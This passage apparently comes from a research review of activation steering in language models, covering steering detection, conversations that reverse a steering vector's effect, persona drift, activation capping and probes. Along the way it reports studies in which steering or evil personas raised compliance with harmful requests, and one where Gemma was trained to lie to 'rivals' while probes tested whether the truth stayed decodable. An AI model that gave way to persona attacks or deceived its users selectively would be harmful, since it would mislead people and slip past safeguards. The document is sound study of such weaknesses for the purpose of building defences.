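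The experimenters then steered five of these models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. Detection didn't protect the trained models, which all gave the targeted wrong answer more often than their original versions, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Some of the difference arose because strong steering made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen2.5-32B's replies were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and tended to give the wrong answer.

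The experimenters also steered Qwen2.5-32B towards complying with 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often it complied.

| Version | Without steering | At the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 19% |
| Detection-trained | 23% | 55% |

Steering had a larger effect on the trained model in percentage points (32 against 18), but a larger effect on the original in log-odds (about 3.1 against 1.4). The original's starting count was a single reply, but its log-odds shift would still be larger if the count had been four. This test therefore does not establish that detection training made the model easier to steer. It does show that the training damaged the model's refusals even without steering, and that a model trained to detect steering can still comply with most harmful requests.

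*Steering Awareness* offers two explanations. The internal signal that produces the report may not feed back to cancel the steering, and the fine-tuning may have damaged the model's factual recall and its refusals. Because of the second possibility, the results can't show that detection itself makes a model more vulnerable, but they do show that a model can detect steering without resisting it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08, across models and conditions, between detecting inserted text and resisting it. A model can also recover without detecting a vector, since the unsteered model in the prefilling control restarted with no vector present.

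### When recovery is the right behaviour

The body-positions vector was irrelevant to the question about probability, and raters who knew this would label the context "yield" from the first word. The model was therefore right to return to the question. Its mistake was to digress, and a model that kept discussing body positions to the end would have done worse.

The same recovery would be a failure if the steering were a safeguard that the user is not allowed to override. For example, a model steered towards honesty, against a system prompt to hide its mistakes, might admit an error, write "wait, that's not right", and go back to hiding it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot tell beneficial steering from hostile steering. They did not test steering towards honesty or towards harmful content, so the rate of such reversals is unknown. Whether a recovery counts as a failure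 has to depend on the purpose of the steering, because the restart looks the same in both cases.

Models are less likely to correct a formal tone in this way. A formal answer about a train journey still answers the question, so the model has no digression to abandon. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract features partly because models struggle to recognise such steering as abnormal. Announced restarts are too rare to explain the fall in the formal model's average from 0.9 to 0.4. Even if 7.4 per cent of its replies restarted and became completely informal, the average would fall only to about 0.83.

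Unannounced recovery could have a larger effect, and a single score for each reply would hide it. A reply that starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.1 halfway through can receive the same score as one that stays at 0.5. Scoring the beginning and end of each reply separately would distinguish a model that starts formally and corrects itself from one that the steering vector no longer affects.

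## When conversation changes what a steering direction does

A steering vector can keep its full influence on a model and still produce different behaviour later on, because the conversation has changed how the model uses that direction in its activations. In the additive formula, steering contributes m(w·d) to the log-odds, where d is the steering direction, m is its strength, and w describes how the rest of the model reads the residual stream. Bigelow and colleagues treated w as fixed. If it depends on the context C, then

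steering effect = m(w(C)·d)

An engineer who tests a steering vector in an empty context learns the value of w(C)·d only for that context. After a long conversation, the value could be smaller, which would look like fading, or negative, in which case the vector would push the model opposite to the intended direction.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a conversation after which steering pushed the wrong way. Most of the paper is about how the model's representation of true and false answers changes during a conversation.

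### A direction for factuality

Lampinen and colleagues first looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. A language model wrote the questions, then rewrote each one to reverse its correct answer, so "yes" and "no" were correct equally often.

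They gave Gemma each question with both answers in turn, as though it had already replied, and recorded the residual stream as it read the answer word. A logistic regression, which is a linear probe with a log-odds score φ as its output, then learned to predict whether the answer was true. To summarise a set of questions, they computed

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the true answer to question q and a⁻ is the false one. If a conversation merely blurred the distinction between them, the margin would shrink towards zero. A clearly negative margin means that the model still separates the two answers along this direction, but with the false ones at the "factual" end.

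In a short game, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. In the scripted replies that followed, the model placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and said the Earth was larger than the sun. The margin dropped sharply after the announcement and became negative after the scripted replies. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99 to 11.8 per cent. A direction for ethics, built in the same way from questions about right and wrong, also flipped.

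Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction had captured the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore refitted it on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to identify the true answer in both cases. They used this more robust direction for their main tests on longer conversations.

### Two conversations that turned the direction round

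One test conversation, taken from Shanahan and Singler (2024), was about the model's own consciousness. The other was a role-play in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions, and ended by calling itself a god. The experimenters replayed each conversation to Gemma, which had not written either, and then asked it general questions and questions on the conversation's topic. The table shows the percentage that Gemma answered correctly.

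| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The factuality margin showed the same pattern, staying positive for general questions but becoming negative for questions on the topic of each conversation. This inversion appeared in the layers where Gemma's activations first reliably separated true from false, a little over a third of the way through the network, and continued through the later layers, so reading a later layer would not have avoided it.

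Gemma scored zero per cent on the chakra questions, which means it consistently gave the believer's answer. A model that had lost track of the subject would have guessed and scored about 50 per cent. The change was mostly limited to the topic of conversation, although it spread to questions about the model's identity after the conversation in which the model called itself a god.

The topical question sets were probably small. The percentages fit sets of 18 chakra questions and 22 consciousness questions, in which case the fall from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent is a difference of 11 answers. For the consciousness questions, Lampinen and colleagues treated the model's denial of subjective experience as factual, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions are less open to this objection.

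### Replayed scripts and real conversations

The flip might have been an artifact of replaying someone else's conversation. To check, Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies made it necessary. The representations flipped in much the same way.

This is encouraging for steering experiments, which need to replay the same transcript to both the steered and unsteered models. But it covers only one conversation, and steering reversed after a different one, about chakras. Unsteered models wrote the replies in both versions, so we can't tell what effect a history of steered replies would have.

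Other models may respond differently to a replayed history. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preferences after Wang and colleagues inserted a reply that contradicted them, and GPT-5.1 recovered from the drifted transcripts that Menon and colleagues gave it. Replaying a history to models like these could understate how much they would change in a conversation of their own.

### Playing a part and telling a story

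Lampinen and colleagues think the flips happen because the model is playing a role. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, Gemma's factuality readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A gradual build-up of text on one side can't explain this, because both sides' arguments stayed in the context.

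They also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user said that the model had been under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and in the scripted response the model criticised them. The margin for the chakra questions moved much of the way back but did not become positive again. If the representation had degraded because of the conversation's length, making the conversation longer should not have led to a recovery. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions got worse, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

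Science fiction stories that the model wrote at the user's request changed the readings far less than the conversations had. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them, and one about a language model that becomes conscious and shares Gemma's name changed them somewhat more. The prompt for the sun story asked for ten pages, so a large amount of text on a subject is evidently not enough to change the readings much.

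In the conversations, however, the model made first-person claims turn after turn, while in the story tests it gave a single reply about invented characters. Two stories are too few to show which of these differences matters.

Model size may matter too. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model changed similarly but less, and the 4-billion one barely changed. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the smallest model may just be worse at using its context. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but it scored only 52.2 per cent on the consciousness questions before any conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for the longer test.

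Role-play does not always reverse a model's representation of truth, even in a larger model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested claims that the person would have believed but that are false today, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. With a prompt describing the character, Llama stayed in character on every question about its identity. On a truth probe, scores for the period beliefs rose somewhat relative to those for false claims the person would have rejected, but they did not reach the range of true statements.

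Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers had little effect. In Llama, it raised the period beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When an experimenter challenged these beliefs, the fine-tuned model defended them 14.2 per cent of the time.

Sturgeon and colleagues read the claims in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read answers in the model's turn. This difference is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant change when they moved the claims to the model's turn. It may matter more that the model asserts the disputed claims themselves in the chakras transcript, while a persona prompt only describes a character.

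Results from a more intensive training method fit this explanation. The method taught Llama a character's worldview and had it describe itself as that character. It raised the period beliefs by 0.124, and the model defended them 62.3 per cent of the time. But the two teams also used different models and subjects, so the explanation remains a guess.

### The same push, opposite answers

Steering may not flip even when the reading does, so Lampinen and colleagues tested it separately. They fitted a new direction at the token just before the answer to predict that the answer would be "yes". As before, they trained it on general questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt. They then steered Gemma along this direction on the topical questions, in an empty context and after the full conversation.

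| Questions | Effect in an empty context | Effect after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" |
| Chakras | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" |

Fading alone cannot produce the last result. A vector that loses its influence might add 2 to the log-odds of "yes" at first, then 0.5, then nothing, but it would not start to subtract from them. A change in the baseline can't produce it either, because the experimenters compared answers before and after steering in the same context.

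The choice of scale cannot explain the change in sign either, because converting log-odds to probabilities never changes an effect's sign. The model also had room to move in both directions, since the chakra questions were balanced and a model that gets all of them wrong answers "yes" to about half.

Chance remains a concern, because a vector with no effect would sometimes appear to have a small negative one. The chakras set was small, and only one of the two conversations produced a reversal. The result therefore clearly shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

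The difference between fading and reversal matters to an engineer because the usual response to a fading safeguard is to increase the steering strength. If the effect has faded from 2 to 0.5, doubling the strength should raise it to about 1, but if the effect has reversed to −1, doubling the strength should make it worse, at about −2.

Nobody has established why the reversal occurred. The direction may represent something like "the claim in this question is true", which later layers turn into an answer that depends on the model's role. If that role is to give only false answers, a stronger signal that a claim is true would lead to "no". This might also explain why the reversal did not occur on the consciousness questions, since Gemma still answered 36.4 per cent of them correctly and so had not fully inverted its answers.

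An experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that the same internal edit can properly lead to different outputs depending on the context. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model calculated its next step from the altered state 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another. When they kept the edit but swapped the next move, the model's answer changed to match the new move.

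So an edit to a state the model reasons from should have effects that depend on what comes next, unlike a plain push towards the word "yes". The reversal in Gemma looks more like the effect of an edit. However, Shih and colleagues specially trained their model to keep such a state, and Gemma may work differently.

Lampinen and colleagues are cautious about connecting their two sets of results. They took the factuality readings after the model had received an answer, so they had no straightforward way to test whether those representations affect what it says. The steering test used a different direction at a different token position, where the activations play a different part in the computation, so it doesn't show that the flipped factuality readings caused the reversed steering. Asking the test question might also have changed the role the model was playing.

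### A reversal does not make the change legitimate

In the opposite-day conversation, the user asks for false answers as a game, and raters would label the context "yield". In the chakras conversation, raters would probably label the context "hold" if the user sincerely wants to know whether chakras are real, because a sincere question calls for a true answer however long the model has been talking like a guru. Lampinen and colleagues built a direction without the opposite-day examples, and it flipped in both conversations despite this difference. The flip shows that the model adapted to the conversation, but it can't be used to judge whether the model should have adapted.

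Suppose an operator uses a steering vector to make a health assistant answer accurately, but a long conversation about healing energies reverses the vector's effect, so that it pushes the assistant towards false claims. This is a failure because nobody with authority over the safeguard asked for the change, even though the vector is still at full strength and the model is responding closely to its context. The same reversal might be harmless in an agreed role-play.

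### One vector under several personas

Whether a vector's effect changes with context can also depend on which effect the experimenter measures. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the same Gemma model choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. They calculated how much the model favoured each task from its choices, trained a linear probe to predict those scores, and used the probe's direction as a steering vector. They added this vector to the words of one task in the prompt and subtracted it from the words of the other.

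Steering worked under all six prompted personas, including an evil one. On average, the chance of the model choosing a task rose from about 5 per cent with the strongest steering against it to about 95 per cent with the strongest steering towards it.

In open-ended replies, a vector built the same way had very different effects depending on the persona. Under the evil persona, a moderate push raised a judge's rating of how evil the replies were from 3.14 to 4.9, while under the ordinary assistant persona the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale, at about 1.02, whatever the strength. The same moderate push raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 95 per cent under the evil persona, but compliance reached only 45 per cent under the assistant persona.

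Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies whichever persona is active, but part of the rise in evilness may have a simpler cause, which is that steering stops the model from refusing to play the evil persona. They report the rise on questions such as what makes a life meaningful because these supposedly contain nothing to refuse. In one of their examples, however, the unsteered model refused to play the persona even on that question, and steering removed the refusal.

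An experimenter who counted choices would call this vector stable, but one who rated evilness would say that its effect depended almost entirely on the persona. A formality vector could be misleading in the same way. If it actually promoted staying in character, it would make an assistant more formal but make a pirate talk more like a pirate. The steered model could then score lower on formality than the unsteered one after the user's request at turn 8.

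These results come from one model. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar vector predicted the model's preferences well but barely steered its choices, though that test used only ten pairs of tasks.

The direction that represents a trait may change with context. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for traits such as assertiveness differ with the persona the model adopts during extraction, and that these differences go along with differences in how the vectors steer. An engineer whose formality vector has stopped working at turn 12 could therefore build a new one from conversations of that length. If the new vector works at the same strength and the old one doesn't, the model can still be steered towards formality, but the old vector no longer points in the right direction.

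### A stored vector is a fixed average

A vector can also become less useful when the question changes, even if the model's representations don't change. Jumle (2026) tested this in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* by using steering vectors to store what a user had said. For a sentence such as "I can't stand jazz music", Jumle ran the model on a few follow-up messages with the sentence in the context and again with a reference in its place, then averaged the difference in the residual stream. In a later conversation without the sentence, the system added the stored average at three late layers whenever the topic matched.

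When the sentence is in the context, the model can use attention to retrieve from it whatever is relevant to the current question. The stored vector adds the same thing regardless of the question, so Jumle predicted that the vector would keep only the sentence's effects that are the same for every later question.

Stored vectors should then work badly for facts, because each fact matters to only a few questions. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B were tested on tasks that required facts such as a dog's name. They used the fact properly in 96 and 98 per cent of replies when it was in the context, but in at most 15 and 12 per cent when it was supplied as a stored vector. Stronger steering produced replies like "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

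In a separate test, Jumle swapped activations between prompts that contained different names for the dog. Swapping them where the name had been stated changed the answer completely, while swapping them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. The model evidently retrieves the name from the position where the user wrote it, and a steering vector doesn't supply such a position.

Broad preferences did better, as expected. Being vegetarian, for example, affects most questions about food in the same way. Jumle scored replies from −1 (against the user's preference) to 1 (in line with it). At a moderate strength, the vectors raised the average score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, while the sentence itself raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. At double that strength, the judge rated 61 per cent of the smaller model's replies and 41 per cent of the larger model's as incoherent,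 and the gain was no longer clear. Judges from other model families were less strict about coherence and, by majority vote, still found a gain, so the useful range of strengths depends partly on the judge.

This suggests another way for a constant formality vector to appear to fade. A vector built from business letters captures what those letters have in common. If the conversation moves from tax forms to a bedtime story, where formality would take a different shape, the vector may have little effect. A prompt instruction to be formal would let the model adapt its formality to the story. The loss could appear within two turns, because it would depend on the kind of request rather than the amount of context. However, Jumle did not test tone, and a formal tone may be general enough to survive, as the preference for vegetarian food did.

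Which way a vector pushed also depended on what Jumle subtracted to make it. To store the dislike of jazz, he could subtract the activations for the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan". Vectors built this way moved replies away from what the user disliked, by 0.23 and 0.25 in the two models. He could also subtract the average activations for similar statements of dislike about rock, classical music and so on. Those vectors moved replies towards the disliked thing, by 0.38 and 0.37, and the larger model recommended Miles Davis. This is probably because subtracting other dislikes removes the dislike and leaves the topic of jazz. The result comes from only seven or eight dislikes per model, but it held under most of the judges.

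A vector like this pushes the wrong way from the first turn. An experimenter who tested it only at turn 12 could easily conclude that the conversation had reversed its effect. Lampinen and colleagues could attribute their reversal to the chakras conversation because they had first shown that, without it, the same vector pushed towards "yes".

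## Role-play requests and persona drift

Legitimate and illegitimate changes are hardest to tell apart in role-play. A model leaves its default character when it talks like a pirate at the user's request, but also when it starts acting, without being asked, as a lonely user's only friend. Researchers call the unrequested change persona drift, but the best-known way of measuring it would register requested changes too.

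### A direction for the default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed that measure in *The Assistant Axis*. Training gives most chat models the character of a helpful, professional Assistant, and the researchers looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates this character from others. They had the model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester, ghost and leviathan, using five different system prompts per role. A judge model identified the replies in which the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the residual stream over those replies to get a vector for that role. They got a vector for the default Assistant by asking the same questions with neutral system prompts or none.

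The Assistant Axis is a difference of means:

axis = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

The projection of a reply onto the axis is h·v, where h is the reply's average activation and v is the axis scaled to length 1. A high value means the model is close to its default character, and a low value means it is closer to the average of the other characters. The projection doesn't show which character the model is playing.

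In all three models that Lu and colleagues studied, the role vectors also differed from one another mainly in how similar they were to the Assistant. In Qwen 3 32B, the pirate was among the five roles least similar to the default. Asking the model to play a pirate should therefore lower the projection a lot, even when the model does exactly what the user wants. A steady projection doesn't guarantee steady behaviour either, because the main dimensions of the role vectors explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations on ordinary chats.

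### Where conversations moved the model

Lu and colleagues then tracked the projection through simulated conversations. The target models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no system prompt. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user. Each pairing of target and user model had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI.

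The models mostly stayed near their default persona in coding and writing and moved well away from it in the other two domains, whichever model played the user. Gemma moved somewhat in writing, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. That movement looks legitimate, but a user who describes a painful experience hasn't asked the model to take on a new character.

Nobody was steering the models, so these curves show a moving baseline and not steering decay.

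### What the latest message predicts

A falling average could mean that the default character gradually weakens over the conversation, or that the model responds to each message as it comes and the messages become more personal. Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages for each target model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. From these, they predicted the projection of the next reply using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages extreme coefficients. The latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance (R²) in the reply's projection, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

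Two simple models show why this favours tracking of the current message:

tracking: position now = effect of the latest message + noise

accumulation: position now = previous position + push from the latest message + noise

If persona drift accumulated across messages, the latest message should predict the change in position well but the position itself poorly, because the position would also reflect the effects of all earlier messages. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicted the position well and the change poorly.

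The R² for change would also be low if the model's position tracked the latest message. The change would then depend on the difference between that message and the one before it, but the regression used only the latest. If successive messages were unrelated, the R² for change would be half that for position. Messages in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, which lowers it further.

However, that resemblance also makes the regression inconclusive. A disclosure at turn 12 of a therapy-like conversation usually follows eleven similar messages, so the latest message partly indicates what came before. Suppose that half of all conversations lower the projection by 1 at every turn for 15 turns, the other half raise it by 1, and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The drift here is pure accumulation, yet if the latest message identified only the type of conversation,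 a regression on that message would get an R² of about 0.74 for position and 0.11 for change, very close to the published results.

One of the case studies gives more direct support for tracking. Qwen had been playing a criminal, and its projection was far from the Assistant's. When the user moved on to practical how-to questions, the projection returned to the normal range. Qwen, which had complied with earlier harmful requests, then refused one in half of the runs. If the length of the conversation had caused the drift, more turns should not have reversed it. But this is one conversation, and the practical questions may have affected the projection indirectly, by adding ordinary replies to the history.

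### Crossing histories with final messages

An experimenter could settle the question by pairing every history with every final message. The table shows how the four pairings of two histories and two final messages would score on an invented scale where 10 is closest to the Assistant.

| History | Final message | If only the latest message matters | If the effect accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten turns of coding | Coding question | 8 | 8 |
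| Ten turns of coding | Personal disclosure | 2 | 7 |
| Ten turns of disclosure | Coding question | 8 | 3 |
| Ten turns of disclosure | Personal disclosure | 2 | 2 |

The two accounts differ only in the middle rows, and natural conversations contain few of these combinations. Repeating the test with two turns of history and again with twenty would show whether the effect grows with length or appears as soon as there is any history.

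The final message has to make sense after any history. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) took 180 real conversations and had a model answer the last message with and without the earlier ones. In 44.7 per cent of cases, after weighting the sample, the two answers differed in ways that could change what the user did. Some of these differences arose because a message such as "Which one would you choose?" means little alone, and some may be due to chance, since the model answered each message only once per condition. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) avoids the problem of unclear final messages by using a fixed script of five user messages, with a version of the last one that can stand alone.

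The history also contains the model's own replies, which may matter more than the user's messages. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a way to separate the effects of the two by replaying the user's messages with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged".

The closest published test to a full crossing is *ContextEcho*. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of long sessions with coding assistants and asked the model an unrelated personal question at each one, such as what its favourite programming language was. They asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the default assistant's manner, in which a model typically says that it has no preferences.

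After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower than they did after the filler. The final message was the same in both cases, so the preceding context must also matter. Across 57 sessions, the effect was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real one. Real working text of almost any kind seems to make some models respond in a more personal manner early on, and more of it adds little.

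The size of the effect is less certain. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of only 0.165, and a combined score from two judges could not be distinguished from zero. The gap also varies widely between models. In tests from September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

These results can be consistent with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed near the default in coding, because the two studies measured different replies. Lu and colleagues measured replies to the coding questions themselves, while Ding and colleagues measured replies after changing the subject. A model could sound like the usual assistant throughout a debugging session and then answer "Python" when asked for its favourite language.

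Recent text could also reverse the shift. When Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder that the model was an AI without preferences, along with an example of a terse reply, Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content raised the score to at most 2.16. This suggests that recent messages can outweigh a long history, although reminding the model that it has no preferences almost tells it how to answer.

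### Angels, demons and distance

Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts harmful replies. Lu and colleagues had their models play each of the 275 roles while answering a harmless question, then asked a harmful one on the next turn. The projection of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at r = 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful replies.

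Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, so a high projection is a fairly good sign of safety. When the projection is low, safety depends on the character, and many users want characters far from the Assistant. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) quotes users of the role-play service Character.AI who use it to develop stories and get past writer's block. Researchers, including Lu and colleagues, also have models play ordinary users to test chatbots, and sounding like an assistant is a fault in that role. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that simulated users were more realistic when the model's activations lay further along a direction for the user's role (r = 0.43).

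A return to the default can also be a failure. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. If the pirate from turn 8 sounds like a polite assistant again by turn 16 without the user asking it to stop, the projection has recovered even though the model has stopped doing what the user wanted. The projection therefore can't replace the "hold" and "yield" labels.

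### Capping the projection

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models near their default, with a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, it applies

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is now the activation at a single token and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. This is the core of DIAL's edit, with one fixed direction and threshold per layer instead of new ones for every token.

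Capping pushes hardest when the model has moved furthest from its default. If the steering effect falls to zero, the model may have returned to its default without help, so the fall alone does not show that steering has decayed.

Capping worked best with τ set to about the average projection of the model's ordinary Assistant replies. At that setting, it probably makes small changes to a large share of ordinary replies, although Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, describes it as a light-touch method that acts only when activations leave their normal range. When the model plays a pirate, capping would also pull its activations at the capped layers all the way back to the Assistant's average.

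Lu and colleagues capped eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama, at every token. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful replies, capping cut the rate of such replies by nearly 60 per cent (roughly 50 per cent in Anthropic's summary). After a 60 per cent cut, a model that had complied with 80 of 100 such requests would still comply with 32. The team chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

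Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall, and some settings raised them slightly. In replayed conversations with users who were delusional or in distress, the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and isolation, and instead suggested contact with other people. Those users had not asked for a new character, so keeping the model near its default was the right response.

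### What capping may do to wanted role-play

Lu and colleagues did not measure how capping affects legitimate role-play, because none of the four benchmarks involves playing a character. They did apply capping to role-plays in the 1,100 prompts and the conversation with the criminal, but these were meant to draw out harmful replies. In that conversation, Qwen still accepted the part but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Capping therefore doesn't seem to rule out role-play altogether, but it could frustrate a novelist if a criminal character keeps suggesting lawful alternatives.

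Two other findings suggest that a cap would have some drawbacks. Anthropic reports that a constant push towards the Assistant made models more resistant to role-play prompts, and a cap applies the same push whenever the projection is low. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found signs that the internal features separating the Assistant from role-play partly overlap with those separating it from storytelling. A cap on one set of features could therefore affect the other.

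*ANIMASK* (2026) had six uncapped models act out forty stories and found that the requested personas stayed recognisable, while the models' defaults limited what the characters did. A cap could restrict the characters' actions further without changing a pirate's accent, and a judge who scored only the accent would miss that damage.

Later studies also found cases where moving a model along the axis did not change the behaviour in question. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant after a coding session by adding a vector at one layer. The projection recovered, but the model's answers to personal questions did not become more assistant-like and scored slightly lower. They tested constant steering at four strengths and did not check fluency, so the result doesn't show that capping would also fail. *Social Priors* (2026) used the published capping settings for Qwen on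 models that fine-tuning had moved away from the Assistant. Capping barely changed the trained-in beliefs the paper measured. Beliefs learned in training may be harder to remove by capping than a character that comes from the conversation.

A fair test would run harmless and harmful role-plays with and without the cap, and score character and harm separately. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) has a suitable rubric for games with a villain. The villain has to ease off when the player signals discomfort but stay lightly in character where appropriate, and a generic policy lecture counts as a fault when a short pause in character would do. A capped model that dropped every role at the first sign of menace would lose marks on this rubric, even if it never wrote anything harmful.

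## What probes can show about a lost steering effect

Suppose that by turn 12 the formal model's steering effect has fallen from 2 to 0.5 in log-odds, although the engineer still adds the same vector at every word. Reading the activations might show where the effect was lost. An experimenter can check whether the added vector is still present in the residual stream, whether a probe can still decode formality, and whether the model uses what the probe decodes. The answers can differ, and reading activations alone can settle only the first two questions.

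### Reading back the vector

The obvious way to check for the vector is to project the residual stream onto it. Write v̂ for the steering vector scaled to length 1 and ‖v‖ for its original length. Just after the edit, the projection is

v̂·h′ = v̂·(h + αv) = v̂·h + α‖v‖

The engineer chose the value of the last term. If the steered and unsteered models read the same transcript, and the engineer steers only one layer, then h is the same in both, because the edit doesn't affect the layers below it. The two projections therefore differ by exactly α‖v‖ at both turn 1 and turn 12, even if the vector no longer changes any words in the output. The comparison confirms only that the software added the vector.

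A trained formality probe has the same problem at that layer. If the probe is linear with weights w, steering adds α(w·v) to its score in every context, before any conversion to a probability. That shift can't decay, so any change in the score across contexts must come from the baseline part.

A later layer is more informative because the layers in between could have cancelled the vector. Here too the experimenter should subtract the unsteered reading from the steered one on the same transcript. If the difference along v is smaller at turn 12 than at turn 1, the intervening layers are now cancelling more of the vector or reinforcing it less. The steering effect can still weaken when the difference stays the same, because most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. A difference of the same size then has less influence if the rest of the stream has grown.

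### When two labels always agree

To test whether formality is still decodable, the experimenter needs a probe that detects formality rather than something that usually accompanies it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily the data used to fit a probe can fail to distinguish the two.

In the experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter from a code that changes on every trial. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for doing this until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested.

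On ally trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted on these trials to find the truth therefore gets the same labels as one fitted to find the prescribed answer, so the two are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It matters which label the probe tracks only on rival trials, where the two labels are opposites.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, so on rival trials

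AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The truth could therefore still be decoded from those activations, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide or discard it.

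The mixed fitting set had 700 trials and the ally set had about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal size. The result therefore shows that the true bit was still decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More ally trials alone would not have removed the ambiguity, because their labels would still have agreed.

The game is also very simple, with one-token answers, and the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading the bit copied from the prompt. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two queue lengths. A mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but in this version no model learned through rewards to deceive rivals selectively.

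Perfect aliasing doesn't always produce a reversed score. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The labels are consistent with both readings, so only cases where the readings conflict can show which one a particular probe tracks.

A formality probe could easily have this flaw. Suppose an experimenter fits it on chats in which users always get the tone they want, formal or casual. Replies in these chats are formal exactly when the user wants formality, so the probe could be tracking either one. Then, at turn 8 of a new chat, the user asks the model to talk like a pirate, but the steered model stays formal. If the probe tracks the request, its score drops even though the tone hasn't changed, and the experimenter may report a loss of steering when the problem is wrongful holding.

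### Frozen and refitted probes

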